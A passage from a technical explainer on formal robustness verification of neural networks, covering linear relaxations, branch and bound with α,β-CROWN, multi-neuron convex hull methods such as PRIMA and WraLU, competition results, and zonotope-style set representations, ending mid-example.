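The first step requires a range for every hidden neuron's input, which the same algorithm computes. Like c·y, a neuron's input is a linear function of the previous layer's values, so one backward pass gives an upper bound and another gives a lower bound. The verifier starts at the first hidden layer, where the ranges are exact because no ReLU has been applied yet, and works towards the output.

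The worked example in Singh and colleagues' paper has the same first layer as the small network here, followed by a second hidden layer with neurons p = ReLU(h₁ + h₂) and q = ReLU(h₁ − h₂). Before drawing lines for p, the verifier must bound h₁ + h₂. Interval arithmetic gives [0, 4] and backward substitution gives [0, 3], while the true range is [0, 2]. The example's outputs are p + q + 1 and q. Bounding them separately gives a margin of at least −1, which doesn't prove that the first output is always larger, but treating their difference as a new output cancels q before any relaxation and gives a margin of at least 1.

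Loose ranges in one layer loosen the bounds in later layers, because the upper line overshoots the ReLU more when the range is wider. The overshoot is largest at a = 0, where it equals −ul/(u − l). Doubling both endpoints doubles it, from 0.5 for the range [−1, 1] to 1 for [−2, 2]. Ranges estimated from sampled inputs would be narrower, but the offsets would no longer be guaranteed to be valid bounds.

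One backward pass through L layers of at most n neurons takes on the order of n²L operations. In an ACAS Xu network, with six hidden layers of 50 neurons, five inputs and five outputs, a face takes about 13,000 multiplications. Computing the ranges of the 300 hidden neurons takes about 2.6 million, because each neuron needs two passes, each covering only the layers before it. These ranges don't depend on c, so all the faces can share them. The 50 faces of the full octagon template for five outputs then take only another 650,000. Graphics processors suit this work because the program can stack the directions as rows of a matrix and carry them back through the network together.

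Stopping the substitution early gives a faster answer. Singh and colleagues note that a pass can end at any hidden layer and use the ranges stored there, or that the full pass back to the input can be run for only some neurons. Both shortcuts are sound, but they lose any cancellation in the layers they skip.

### Choosing the lower slopes

The slope α of the lower line is a free choice, and a bad one can ruin a proof. The small network's margin is y₁ − y₂ = 2h₂ + 0.5, so a lower bound on the margin uses the lower line for h₂:

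y₁ − y₂ ≥ 2α(x₁ − x₂) + 0.5 ≥ 0.5 − 4α.

With α = 0 the bound is 0.5, which is exact and proves robustness. With α = 1 it is −3.5, which is worse than the −1.5 from bounding the two outputs separately with interval arithmetic.

DeepPoly picks whichever of the slopes 0 and 1 leaves the smaller area between the two lines, which is slope 0 when u ≤ −l and slope 1 otherwise. In the small network the areas are equal and DeepPoly takes slope 0 by convention, so the proof succeeds. If x₁ could go up to 1.1 instead of 1, the range of x₁ − x₂ would become [−2, 2.1] and the rule would switch to slope 1. The bound on the margin would then drop to −3.5, although the true minimum would still be 0.5. This can happen because the rule considers only how well the lines fit the neuron and ignores how the neuron's output affects the face being bounded.

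The best slope for the lower line can also lie strictly between 0 and 1. For example, ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x) has a maximum of 0.5 for x in [−1, 1]. The upper line for the first ReLU is 0.75x + 0.75 and the lower line for the second is αx, so the difference is at most 0.75 + (0.75 − α)x. The resulting bound is 1.5 when α = 0 and 1 when α = 1, but it falls to 0.75 when α = 0.75 because the x term cancels.

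α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, the same kind of step-by-step improvement that people use to train networks. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a sound bound, so the search can stop at any moment and keep its best result. Different faces can use different slopes for the same neuron. According to Ladner and colleagues, the competition version optimises the ranges of the hidden neurons together with the final bound.

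Better slopes don't lower the upper bound on y₁. Its formula has only positive coefficients, so it uses only upper lines, and no straight line fits more tightly above a ReLU than the one through its endpoints. Lowering the bound below 3.5 requires either relaxing both neurons jointly or using smaller ranges.

### Splitting the input

Cutting the input box into pieces makes the ranges smaller. The largest of the output bounds on the pieces is then a bound for the whole box. If x₁ lies in [0, 1], both neuron inputs lie in [−1, 2], the upper line becomes 2(a + 1)/3, and y₁ is at most 3.17. If x₁ lies in [−1, 0], y₁ is at most 1.83, so the bound for the whole box is 3.17. Halving the range of x₂ instead happens to give the same bound.

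Branch and bound splits again only those pieces whose bounds do not yet prove the property. To prove y₁ ≤ 3, for instance, it does not need to split the half with the bound of 1.83. Cutting the other half at x₂ = 0 gives two squares, each with a bound of exactly 3, so three pieces complete the proof.

Samples can show which pieces to split. Reach-LP, a method for networks that control physical systems, runs the network on random inputs to estimate the range of its outputs, then splits the pieces whose bounds exceed the sampled values by the most. In the small network, the sample (0.9, 0.1) rules out any offset below 2.3, so splitting the half with the bound of 1.83 can't lower the offset, even if that bound is loose. A misleading sample can waste computation, but it can't make the result unsound, because the pieces still cover the whole input box and each has a proven bound.

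In a control problem, the face bounds the system's next state instead of the network's outputs. If the next state is Ax + Bf(x), Reach-LP bounds c·Bf(x) by a linear formula p·x + q and adds c·Ax before maximising. A controller that pushes a system back towards its target partly cancels the system's own motion, and adding the two terms first preserves that cancellation.

Splitting input ranges works well for ACAS Xu, which has only five inputs. For a colour image with 3,072 pixel values, halving every range would produce 2³⁰⁷² pieces, and halving just one barely narrows the ranges of the hidden neurons. PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, therefore splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks.

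### Splitting on neurons

Splitting a neuron creates two cases, one where its input is at least 0 and one where it is at most 0. The ReLU is linear in each case, so its relaxation becomes exact. In the small network, splitting on h₂ alone leaves the bound on y₁ at 3.5, because the relaxation of h₁ is still loose when h₂ is on. When h₂ is off, y₁ is at most 2.5, and that case needs no further splitting. Splitting the other case on h₁ gives a bound of 2.5 in both subcases, so three cases are enough to obtain the exact bound.

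Cutting the input parallel to the axes never quite gets there. A small square with a corner at (1, 1) always contains points on both sides of the line x₁ = x₂, so h₂ stays unstable on it. If the square has side δ, the bound is 2.5 + 0.5δ. The table gives the bounds when each input's range has equal pieces, along with the area of the octagon enclosure, whose other faces are already exact:

| Relaxation and splitting | Pieces | Upper limit on y₁ | Octagon area |
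|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic, no splitting | 1 | 4.5 | 8 |
| Linear relaxation, no splitting | 1 | 3.5 | 7 |
| One input halved | 2 | 3.17 | 6.2 |
| Both inputs halved | 4 | 3.0 | 5.75 |
| Both inputs quartered | 16 | 2.75 | 4.9 |
| Both neurons split | 3 | 2.5 | 4 |

Unlike an input split, a neuron split usually produces pieces that are not boxes. In the earlier example with margin 2h₂ + 0.5, when h₂ is on, its output is exactly x₁ − x₂, so the margin is 2(x₁ − x₂) + 0.5. Minimising this over the original square gives −3.5, at the point (−1, 1). That point lies outside this case, because h₂ is off there, but the box calculation still includes it. The bound is therefore worse than before, even though the relaxation is now exact.

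β-CROWN fixes this without solving a linear program. In the case where h₂ is on, x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, so subtracting β(x₁ − x₂) from the margin for any β ≥ 0 can only lower it. This gives

y₁ − y₂ ≥ (2 − β)(x₁ − x₂) + 0.5,

and with β = 2 the right-hand side is 0.5 at every point of the square. Each split neuron gets its own β, which the tool optimises by gradient ascent together with the slopes. The multipliers do the same job as the weights that prove a linear programming bound, and they need not be optimal to give a sound answer.

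Splitting k neurons can produce up to 2ᵏ cases, so the verifier needs to finish most of them early. The 2025 version of α,β-CROWN added a method that removes the parts of a piece that can't contain a violation, then tightens the neuron ranges on what remains. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) that this cut both the problem size and the running time by more than half on stability proofs for neural controllers.

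### Cutting the input along slanted hyperplanes

A cut through the input space can have the same effect as a neuron split if it follows the boundary where the neuron switches on. Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, illustrate their method with a network that computes the larger of two numbers x and y in [0, 1] as ReLU(x) + ReLU(y − x). The output never exceeds 1, but interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2 and linear relaxation gives 1.5. No finite number of cuts parallel to the axes brings either bound down to 1, because some piece always straddles the line x = y at the corner (1, 1).

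Their tool, DCut, cuts along that line. Each half of the square is a triangle, so DCut encloses it in a box in rotated coordinates, proportional to y − x and y + x. It finds the box by solving small linear programs whose only variables are the network's inputs, however many neurons the network has. On the half where y ≥ x, the bound in the new coordinates is still 1.5, because the rotated box extends beyond the original square. But the second ReLU is now known to be on. When DCut repeats the calculation in the original coordinates with that ReLU fixed on, the output simplifies to y, which is at most 1. The other half works the same way.

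In deeper layers, the boundary where a neuron switches on is generally not flat in the input space. DCut therefore splits the input region into up to three pieces, using linear lower and upper bounds on the neuron's input. The neuron is on where the lower bound is at least 0 and off where the upper bound is at most 0. Its state remains undecided in the piece between them. Hjort and Rezine don't guarantee that the splitting terminates.

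They tested DCut on ACAS Xu against ReluVal, a 2018 tool that halves one input range at a time. DCut analysed fewer pieces in 93.53% of the tasks. In one case it finished with 64 proven pieces, compared with 33,000 for ReluVal, and in a harder case with 17,532, compared with 621,592. But DCut was faster in only 11.58% of the tasks, because solving the linear programs takes longer than halving a range. Still, 90.62% of the tasks took less than ten seconds, and the slowest took 146 seconds.

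The experiment shows that slanted cuts need fewer pieces, but not that they help a modern verifier. ReluVal lacks optimised slopes and neuron splits, and α,β-CROWN solved all 186 ACAS Xu tasks in the 2026 competition within the 116-second limit for each. Hjort and Rezine suggest combining their cuts with α,β-CROWN's optimised bounds, and using the cuts selectively where a property depends on strong correlations between inputs.

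### How well this works on image classifiers

In 2019, Singh and colleagues tested DeepPoly on handwritten digits and small colour photographs, using networks with up to 88,500 hidden neurons and the first 100 test images from each dataset. It was more precise than three earlier tools on every benchmark. DeepPoly didn't split on neurons, so when the relaxation was too loose to prove an image robust, it couldn't determine whether the image was robust or not.

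Tools that add splitting now settle most of the competition's tasks. In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 in the main track, or 94%, where solving a task means either proving the property or finding a counterexample. That figure is flattering, because 1,080 of the tasks concern small sentence classifiers with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, and the tool solved every one of them. The results on image classifiers vary more:

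| Image classifiers | Parameters | Time limit per task, 2026 | Solved by α,β-CROWN, 2025 | Solved by α,β-CROWN, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| TinyImageNet, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 87.5% | 88.5% |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 62.5% | 61.5% |

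Of the 200 CIFAR-100 tasks in 2026, the tool proved 127, refuted 33 and left 40 undecided. The rise from 64.5% may be partly due to the random choice of images. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table but doesn't have the lowest score, partly because some of its tasks change only a single pixel, so the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The transformers are much smaller, but their attention layers multiply neuron values together, and the relaxation has to bound those products too.

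The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks leave out images that plain CROWN can verify, so these percentages understate how many ordinary test images the tool could handle. However, the CIFAR-100 networks were trained with CROWN, which tends to tighten their bounds and raise the percentages.

SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry in 2026, gives some idea of how much splitting contributes. It searches for a counterexample, then runs CROWN, then α-CROWN, and stops if these fail. It proved 544 properties in the main track, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. SuperSimple proved 120 properties on a malware classifier, compared with 121 for α,β-CROWN, and 54 on ACAS Xu, compared with 139. It proved none on CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet. Some of this gap may reflect hardware, because SuperSimple ran without a GPU.

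Another 2026 benchmark uses a generator called ReluSplitter, which rewrites a network to have more unstable neurons but compute exactly the same outputs. The benchmark's 120 tasks include both rewritten networks and some of the originals. α,β-CROWN solved all 120, and SuperSimple solved 52. The extra neurons don't change any true offset, so any added difficulty comes from the relaxation.

The runner-up in 2026, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 tasks in the main track. It combines α-CROWN-style slope optimisation with several other methods and a branch-and-bound solver. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. A competitive verifier of this kind no longer takes years to program, although checking that its proofs are sound is a separate task.

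A tool can score highly even when some of its proofs are wrong. In 2025 the NNV tool reported proofs for 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 tasks, far more than α,β-CROWN. But α,β-CROWN had found counterexamples for 29 of the tasks, so at least 19 of NNV's proofs had to conflict with a counterexample. When Kaulen and colleagues rescored the results with a small tolerance for rounding, NNV received 19 penalties. Such errors are harder to detect in the 2026 transformer benchmark. ACT reported proofs for all 200 tasks, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN, but the benchmark's designers had already removed most of the images for which an attack could find a counterexample. An unsound tool could therefore get a perfect score there without any counterexample exposing its errors.

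A 2026 benchmark tested the limits of this family of methods on whole test sets. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University ran α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers trained to be provably robust, using 10,000 test images for each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. About 5% of the 60,000 runs timed out. On CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 2/255, the standard network classified 83.54% of the images correctly, and the tool proved 66.04% to be both correct and robust. A wider version of the network classified 85.37% correctly, but the proven share fell to 60.28%. Timeouts rose from 6.58% to 14.33%, more than enough to account for that drop, so the wider network may be the more robust of the two.

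## Templates over groups of neurons: k-ReLU, PRIMA and WraAct

Even a linear program that keeps the whole triangle around each ReLU gives the small network a bound of 3.5 on y₁, which is 1 too high. At the input (1, 0), the program lets both hidden neurons output 1.5, so h₁ + h₂ can reach 3, although no input takes the sum above 2. Each triangle is the tightest convex shape around its neuron, so all the slack comes from ignoring how the two neurons depend on each other. This limit is called the single-neuron convex barrier. In *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022), Ferrari, Müller and colleagues credit it to a 2019 paper by Hadi Salman and colleagues.

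Adding the inequality h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2 to the relaxation gives the exact bound y₁ ≤ 2.5 and shrinks the area of the octagon enclosure from 7 to 4 without any splitting. Multi-neuron methods find such inequalities automatically. They put a template polytope around the inputs of a few neurons at a time, then work out which outputs the ReLUs can produce from it. The template now bounds values inside the network, but its purpose is still to lower the offsets of the output faces.

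### From a template on the inputs to faces on the outputs

Gagandeep Singh, the first author of the DeepPoly paper, introduced the first method of this kind, k-ReLU, with three co-authors in 2019. Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues (2022), in *PRIMA*, built on it. Both methods follow the same steps:

1. Choose groups of k neurons from a layer, leaving out any ReLU that is always on or always off, since it needs no relaxation.
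2. Enclose each group's inputs a₁, …, aₖ in a template polytope whose directions have coefficients −1, 0 or 1. There are 3ᵏ − 1 of these directions: 8 for k = 2, which is the octagon, 26 for k = 3, 80 for k = 4 and 242 for k = 5. A fast single-neuron method such as DeepPoly computes the offsets.
3. Find the convex hull of all the points (a, ReLU(a)) with a in the template polytope, or a slightly larger polytope. It has 2k dimensions, and each of its faces is an inequality that can involve all the group's inputs and outputs.
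4. Add these faces to a linear program that describes the whole network, and maximise c·y for each direction c that needs an offset.

The result is sound because every real run of the network satisfies all the inequalities in the linear program.

In the small network the two neurons form a single group, with inputs a₁ = x₁ + x₂ and a₂ = x₁ − x₂. These satisfy |a₁| + |a₂| ≤ 2, a diamond that the eight template directions fit exactly. The lines a₁ = 0 and a₂ = 0 cut the diamond into four triangles, and both ReLUs are linear on each triangle. The hull's corners are therefore the images of the triangles' corners. In the coordinates (a₁, a₂, h₁, h₂) there are only five of them: (0, 0, 0, 0), (2, 0, 2, 0), (0, 2, 0, 2), (−2, 0, 0, 0) and (0, −2, 0, 0). Their hull has five faces. Four are the familiar lower bounds h₁ ≥ 0, h₁ ≥ a₁, h₂ ≥ 0 and h₂ ≥ a₂. The fifth is new:

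2h₁ + 2h₂ ≤ a₁ + a₂ + 2.

Since a₁ + a₂ = 2x₁, it gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 1 ≤ 2, the missing inequality.

Grouping neurons helps only if the template captures some dependence between their inputs, so the slanted directions are essential here. With a box around the inputs, a₁ and a₂ could vary independently, and the joint hull would be the product of the two separate triangles, because the convex hull of a product of sets is the product of their hulls.

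*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) gets past the barrier without grouping neurons. It relaxes one ReLU at a time, but as a function of all the previous layer's values instead of only the ReLU's own input. If those values range over a box, it can describe the tightest convex relaxation explicitly. In the small network, this relaxation includes h₁ ≤ 1 + x₂ and h₂ ≤ 1 − x₂, which again add up to h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2. Müller and colleagues object that a box describes a deeper layer's values crudely, so the method mostly captures dependence that arises within one layer. The small network doesn't show this weakness, because its only hidden layer comes straight after the input box.

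### Hulls that are only approximately right

Computing the hull exactly soon becomes impractical as the group grows. In tests on random input polytopes, *ReLU Hull Approximation* (Ma, Li and Bai, 2024) reports an average of 0.38 seconds for a group of three neurons and about ten minutes for a group of four, whose hull had some 38,000 faces. k-ReLU computes exact hulls, so it is limited to a few groups of at most three neurons, mostly without overlap.

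PRIMA saves time by working in fewer dimensions. It cuts the template polytope wherever one of the group's inputs is zero, which produces up to 2ᵏ pieces, and then joins the pieces in pairs by taking the hull of each pair. Before each round of joining, it adds one output coordinate, which is linear on each piece. For k = 3, the first hulls therefore have four dimensions instead of six.

PRIMA also approximates each hull. An inequality holds on the hull of two polytopes exactly when it holds on both of them. After rescaling, the inequalities that hold on one polytope form another polytope, called its dual, so the faces of the hull correspond to the corners of the intersection of the two duals. The standard exact algorithm adds the constraints of one dual to the other one by one, and the number of corners can grow very quickly along the way. PRIMA adds them all at once. It draws a line from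 every corner of the first dual that satisfies all the new constraints to every corner that violates one, and records where the line first hits a new constraint. It then repeats this with the two duals swapped and pools the results.

This procedure can miss corners of the overlap, and each missed corner loses a face of the hull, which may make the enclosure looser. The enclosure is still sound, because every point the procedure records lies in both duals and therefore represents an inequality that holds on both pieces. Müller and colleagues prove that the method is exact for polytopes of up to three dimensions and takes polynomial time in the number of corners and faces.

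The loss is small. Across about 360 groups of three neurons, for one image of a handwritten digit, the approximate hulls were about 5% larger in volume than the exact ones, while separate triangles were four times as large. The approximate hulls had 44 faces on average instead of 156, and took about a two-hundredth of the time to compute. Over 100 images, both versions proved 28 robust, but the approximate one took 15.5 seconds per image instead of 133. When the tool also used the hulls to tighten the ranges of individual neurons, the approximate version proved 55 images robust and the exact one 52, because the smaller linear programs reached the time limit less often.

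### Which neurons to put together

A layer with 100 unstable neurons has 161,700 possible groups of three, which is too many to use all of them. PRIMA sorts the neurons by the size of their single-neuron relaxations and divides them into sets, though for ReLU networks one set usually holds the whole layer. Within each set, it picks groups so that any two share at most s neurons. With s = 1, no pair of neurons appears in two groups, so 100 neurons yield at most 1,650 groups of three.

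This rule spreads the groups evenly, without regard to which neurons depend on each other most. Müller and colleagues compared it with random grouping on 100 small colour photographs. With the same number of groups, random grouping achieved about 90% of the rule's improvement in the bound, and it needed about twice as many groups to match the rule. Keeping a tenth of the rule's groups gave 37% of the improvement. For these two methods, then, which groups are chosen matters less than having enough of them.

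Larger groups took much longer in their tests without verifying more images. On a digit classifier with five hidden layers of 100 neurons, the method verified 28 of 100 images with groups of either three or four, but the time per image rose from 6.5 to 54 seconds. When groups of three could share two neurons instead of one, it again verified 28 images and took 68 seconds per image.

### How many more images the groups prove

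Müller and colleagues ran PRIMA on the first 1,000 test images of each dataset and compared it with the other two multi-neuron approaches. The table gives the number of images proved robust and the average time per correctly classified image. The last column gives the number of images for which nobody had found a counterexample, so no sound method could prove more.

| Network | ε | k-ReLU | Tjandraatmadja and colleagues | PRIMA | Not refuted |
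|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 layers of 100 | 0.026 | 441 (307 s) | 429 (137 s) | 510 (159 s) | 842 |
| MNIST, 8 layers of 200 | 0.015 | 506 (464 s) | 528 (3,451 s) | 612 (395 s) | 911 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 0.12 | 347 (477 s) | 436 (55 s) | 640 (51 s) | 733 |
| MNIST, large convolutional, trained for provability | 0.3 | 736 (40 s) | 771 (102 s) | 775 (5.5 s) | 790 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 2/255 | 399 (86 s) | 398 (105 s) | 458 (16 s) | 481 |
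| CIFAR-10, residual, trained for provability | 8/255 | 245 (91 s) | no result | 248 (1.9 s) | 248 |

The paper's abstract reports gains of up to 20%, 30% and 34% more images proved on networks with ReLU, sigmoid and tanh activations. These are percentage points of the images tested. The 20% comes from the third row, where the count rose by 204, from 436 to 640, a relative gain of 47%. The other two figures compare PRIMA with DeepPoly, a single-neuron method, on 100 images per network. The count rose from 43 to 73 on the sigmoid network with the largest gain and from 18 to 52 on the corresponding tanh network. The time per image rose from one second or less to 267 and 186 seconds respectively. Müller and colleagues also chose each ε so that DeepPoly would prove fewer than half the images, which left plenty of room for improvement.

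Only part of this improvement comes from the groups. On the first network in the table, separate triangles proved 21 of 100 images, and groups of three raised this to 28. Using linear programs to tighten the range of each hidden neuron raised the triangles' count to 27. Doing both raised it to 45, a much larger gain than the two separate gains combined, because tighter ranges also make the template polytopes smaller. Also encoding a few layers exactly as mixed-integer linear programs (MILPs), in which some variables must be whole numbers, brought the count to 60, with a total runtime of 189 seconds per image.

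PRIMA had mixed results against β-CROWN, which runs on a GPU. Müller and colleagues stopped β-CROWN before it had split every case. Out of 100 CIFAR-10 images, PRIMA verified 57 on one network and β-CROWN verified 43, and PRIMA took about a quarter as long. On a larger network, PRIMA verified 43 and β-CROWN 46. Müller and colleagues attribute this to their linear programming solver, which ran on a CPU and took up most of the time on large networks.

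PRIMA also bounded the steering angle predicted by a driving network with 107,032 neurons, whose output is a number instead of a class. With pixel changes of up to 2/255, the single-neuron bounds gave a range 19.6 degrees wide on average. PRIMA narrowed it to 17.0 degrees, but took 240 seconds per image instead of 2.4.

### Tilting the template's own faces

*ReLU Hull Approximation* replaces PRIMA's hull computation with a simpler one, called WraLU. The lower faces of a ReLU hull are known in advance. They require each output to be at least 0 and at least its input. WraLU builds the upper faces by tilting the faces of the input polytope, one output at a time, until they touch a corner of the hull.

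The small network shows how. One face of the diamond is a₁ + a₂ + 2 ≥ 0. To bring in h₁, WraLU looks for the largest β with a₁ + a₂ + 2 ≥ βh₁ at every corner. The only corner where h₁ is positive is (2, 0), where the left side is 4 and h₁ is 2, so β = 2. Next it subtracts 2h₁ from the left side and repeats the step for h₂. At the corner (0, 2) the left side is 4 and h₂ is 2, so β is again 2. The result is

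a₁ + a₂ + 2 ≥ 2h₁ + 2h₂,

the same face as before, found with two divisions. An inequality that holds at every corner of a polytope holds on all of it, so the method is sound. At each step WraLU can also tilt the face using h − a instead of h, and it keeps whichever option gives a positive β.

The method isn't exact in general. For the input triangle with a₁ ≥ −1, a₂ ≥ −1 and a₁ + a₂ ≤ 2, Ma and colleagues show that WraLU misses two faces of the true hull, which would require a negative β. The order of the outputs can matter too, so a variant called WraLUX runs two orders and keeps both sets of faces. The averages on random input polytopes were:

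| Method | Time, 3 neurons | Time, 4 neurons | Faces, 4 neurons | Volume, 3 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact hull | 0.38 s | 596 s | 38,035 | 1 |
| WraLUX | 0.0005 s | 0.0010 s | 152 | 1.5 |
| WraLU | 0.0004 s | 0.0008 s | 80 | 2.1 |
| PRIMA's method | 0.0011 s | 0.021 s | 282 | 4.1 |
| Separate triangles | 0.00004 s | 0.00003 s | 12 | 15.3 |

The last column gives volumes as multiples of the exact hull's volume. PRIMA's method has a much larger excess here than the 5% that Müller and colleagues measured, probably because it accepts only inputs in the −1, 0, 1 template. It first had to enclose each random polytope in that template, which added volume to its result. WraLU's advantage in precision should be smaller inside a verifier, where the inputs already have that template shape.

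Ma and colleagues put WraLU into PRIMA and compared this version with the original on 100 correctly classified images per network. On a digit classifier with 1,610 neurons, using groups of four, both versions verified six images that DeepPoly could not. WraLU reduced the number of hull faces from 40.3 million to 15.4 million, but the time spent solving linear programs fell only from 3,786 to 3,181 seconds. The gain was clearer on a wide network with two hidden layers and 2,058 neurons, where DeepPoly verified 50 images, the original PRIMA verified 17 more than DeepPoly, and the WraLU version verified 24 more than DeepPoly.

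WraLU is fast enough to handle groups of five neurons, which the original PRIMA doesn't support. On a classifier with only 110 neurons and ε = 0.03, using a separate triangle for each neuron proved 44 images robust in 21 seconds. The best PRIMA setting, with groups of four, proved 65 in about an hour, and WraLU with groups of five proved 71 in about two hours. Allowing the groups of five to share three neurons instead of two increased the time to 32 hours, and the count dropped to 49.

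Adding valid inequalities can't make an exact relaxation looser, so a drop like this must come from the computation. Ma and colleagues report that rounding errors in hundreds of thousands of faces can make a linear program appear to have no solution, which would mean that the network has no outputs. They count such images as unproved. On a large convolutional digit classifier, this happened so often that WraLU proved only one more image than DeepPoly, while the original PRIMA proved seven more than DeepPoly.

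### Curved activation functions

A sigmoid has no straight pieces, so PRIMA splits its input range in two and encloses the curve between two lines on each part. Computing the exact hull for a group of three sigmoids can take minutes even with these simplified bounds, while PRIMA's approximation takes about 10 milliseconds.

*Convex Hull Approximation for Activation Functions* (Ma, Wang and Bai, 2025) presents WraAct, which extends the wrapping idea to sigmoid, tanh, max-pooling and other functions. WraAct simplifies each function's curve using functions made of two straight pieces, like a ReLU, and then encloses those. On a benchmark of 100 samples, single-neuron bounds alone proved fewer than 10. Adding WraAct's faces raised that to over 40, and WraAct proved up to 20 more samples than PRIMA. It can handle up to eight inputs at once within ten seconds. According to the paper, it finished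 a sample on a residual network with 22,000 neurons within a minute.

### A barrier for every convex relaxation

Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) prove in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that enlarging the groups cannot make the bounds exact for every network. Even if each layer forms a single group and the verifier computes its hull exactly, the error in the bounds can be arbitrarily large. All the proofs have versions in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

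Their example has two inputs in [−1, 1]. The first layer's outputs (u₁, u₂) fill the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two thin arms that run along the axes to (2, 0) and (0, 2). The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, whose smallest value on this set is 1. But the convex hull also contains (1, 1), halfway between the tips of the arms, where the value is 0. A relaxation that handles one layer at a time can't exclude that point, so its lower bound is at most 0. Taking the convex hull of the output set doesn't loosen the bound on a margin, which is linear in the outputs, but taking the hull at a hidden layer can, because the layers that follow are not linear. In the small network, the hidden values form a convex triangle and only a linear layer follows, so one joint face was enough.

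Relaxing several layers together doesn't remove the barrier. The joint hull of all the layers gives exact bounds, but if only a fixed fraction of the layers below 100% is relaxed together, the bounds are inexact for some networks. Mao and colleagues construct such networks by inserting layers that pass their values on unchanged. They insert enough of them that no block of jointly relaxed layers reaches from the first half of the original network to the second. Similar results hold for sigmoid and tanh networks.

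Multi-neuron relaxations can still give exact bounds for some functions where single-neuron relaxations can't. One example is the larger of two numbers in [0, 1], which equals x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and which Hjort and Rezine bounded exactly by cutting the input square in two. Single-neuron relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5, and earlier work cited by Mao and colleagues proves that single-neuron bounds are not exact for any ReLU network that computes this function. k-ReLU also gives 1.5 because it groups only unstable neurons, and this network has just one. If the group also includes the always-on neuron that carries x₂, the joint hull satisfies ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂, which gives the exact bound of 1. Leaving stable neurons out of the groups therefore saves time but can make the bounds too loose to prove a property.

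Mao and colleagues prove that every ReLU network has an equivalent network for which exact layer-by-layer hulls give exact bounds on each output. The proof doesn't provide a practical method, because it constructs the equivalent network by adding layers that clip each output to its true range, and finding that range is the original problem.

Exact answers for arbitrary networks therefore still require splitting. With exact layer hulls, branch and bound never needs more pieces in the worst case than with single-neuron relaxations, and in one example it needs exponentially fewer than with DeepPoly. The theorem assumes that the single-neuron version keeps splitting until every ReLU is fixed on or off, whereas a real verifier stops as soon as its bound proves the property. It also bounds the number of pieces, not the running time, and computing exact hulls of whole layers is far from feasible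 for large networks. Groups of a few neurons are a workable compromise. Mao and colleagues state that all existing branch-and-bound verifiers use single-neuron relaxations, but Ferrari and colleagues had already used PRIMA's faces inside branch and bound in 2022.

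## Octagon-shaped sets passed through the layers: hexatopes and octatopes

Each bound in the last two sections is for a particular face, so a new output direction requires another backward pass or another linear program over the whole network. A verifier can also work forwards, enclosing the possible values at one layer in a set and passing that set through each following layer to the outputs. The final set gives an offset in any direction, including directions chosen later.

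Controllers need such a set at every step. In *The Octatope Abstract Domain for Verification of Neural Networks* (2023), Bak, Dohmen and colleagues argue that loose enclosures become too imprecise over many control cycles and lose the connection between a network's inputs and outputs. They therefore want to compute the output set exactly.

An ordinary octagon isn't well suited to this because of the wrapping effect. Each layer's weights turn its faces, so the verifier has to draw a new octagon around it. The sets in this section avoid the problem by describing each layer's values as

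{Gα + c : α in K},

where K is a polytope called the kernel, G is a matrix and c is a vector. The layer's weights then change only G and c. An octagonal kernel stays octagonal, whatever the weights do to its image.

### Three operations and four kinds of set

Passing such a set through a ReLU network takes three operations:

1. **Affine map.** Applying weights W and biases b turns Gα + c into (WG)α + (Wc + b).
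2. **Intersection with a half-space.** An exact method splits the set where a neuron's input is zero. If the neuron's input is g·α + k, the "on" piece gets the extra kernel constraint g·α + k ≥ 0. The "off" piece gets the opposite constraint, and the neuron's value becomes zero.
3. **Linear optimisation.** The verifier needs each neuron's range to know whether to split at all. At the end, the offset in direction v is v·c plus the maximum of (Gᵀv)·α over K.

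Bak, Dohmen and colleagues (2024), in *The hexatope and octatope abstract domains for neural network verification*, compare four kinds of set, which differ only in the constraints they allow on the kernel:

| Set | Kernel constraints | Computing an offset |
|---|---|---|
| Zonotope | −1 ≤ αᵢ ≤ 1 | add up absolute values |
| Hexatope | bounds on αᵢ and on differences αᵢ − αⱼ | minimum-cost flow |
| Octatope | the same, plus bounds on sums αᵢ + αⱼ | minimum-cost flow on a larger graph |
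| Star set | any linear inequalities | linear program |

For a fixed number of variables, each row allows more shapes than the one above. With unlimited variables, hexatopes can already represent every polytope. The kernel 1 ≥ α₁ ≥ … ≥ αₚ ≥ 0 uses only bounds and differences and has p + 1 corners. An affine map can send these corners to any p + 1 points, and the kernel's image is then the convex hull of those points. But a polytope can have exponentially many corners, so this description may be too large to use. Zonotopes are always symmetric about their centre, however many variables they use, so no zonotope is a triangle.

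### Zonotopes and stars on the small network

A zonotope method usually avoids splitting by enclosing each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines. If the neuron's input a ranges over [l, u], both lines have slope λ = u/(u − l). The lower line is λa and the upper line is λ(a − l). A new variable e in [−1, 1] sets the position between them.

In the small network, both hidden neurons have inputs in [−2, 2], so λ = 0.5 and the lines are 0.5a and 0.5a + 1. This gives

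- h₁ = 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 0.5 + 0.5e₁
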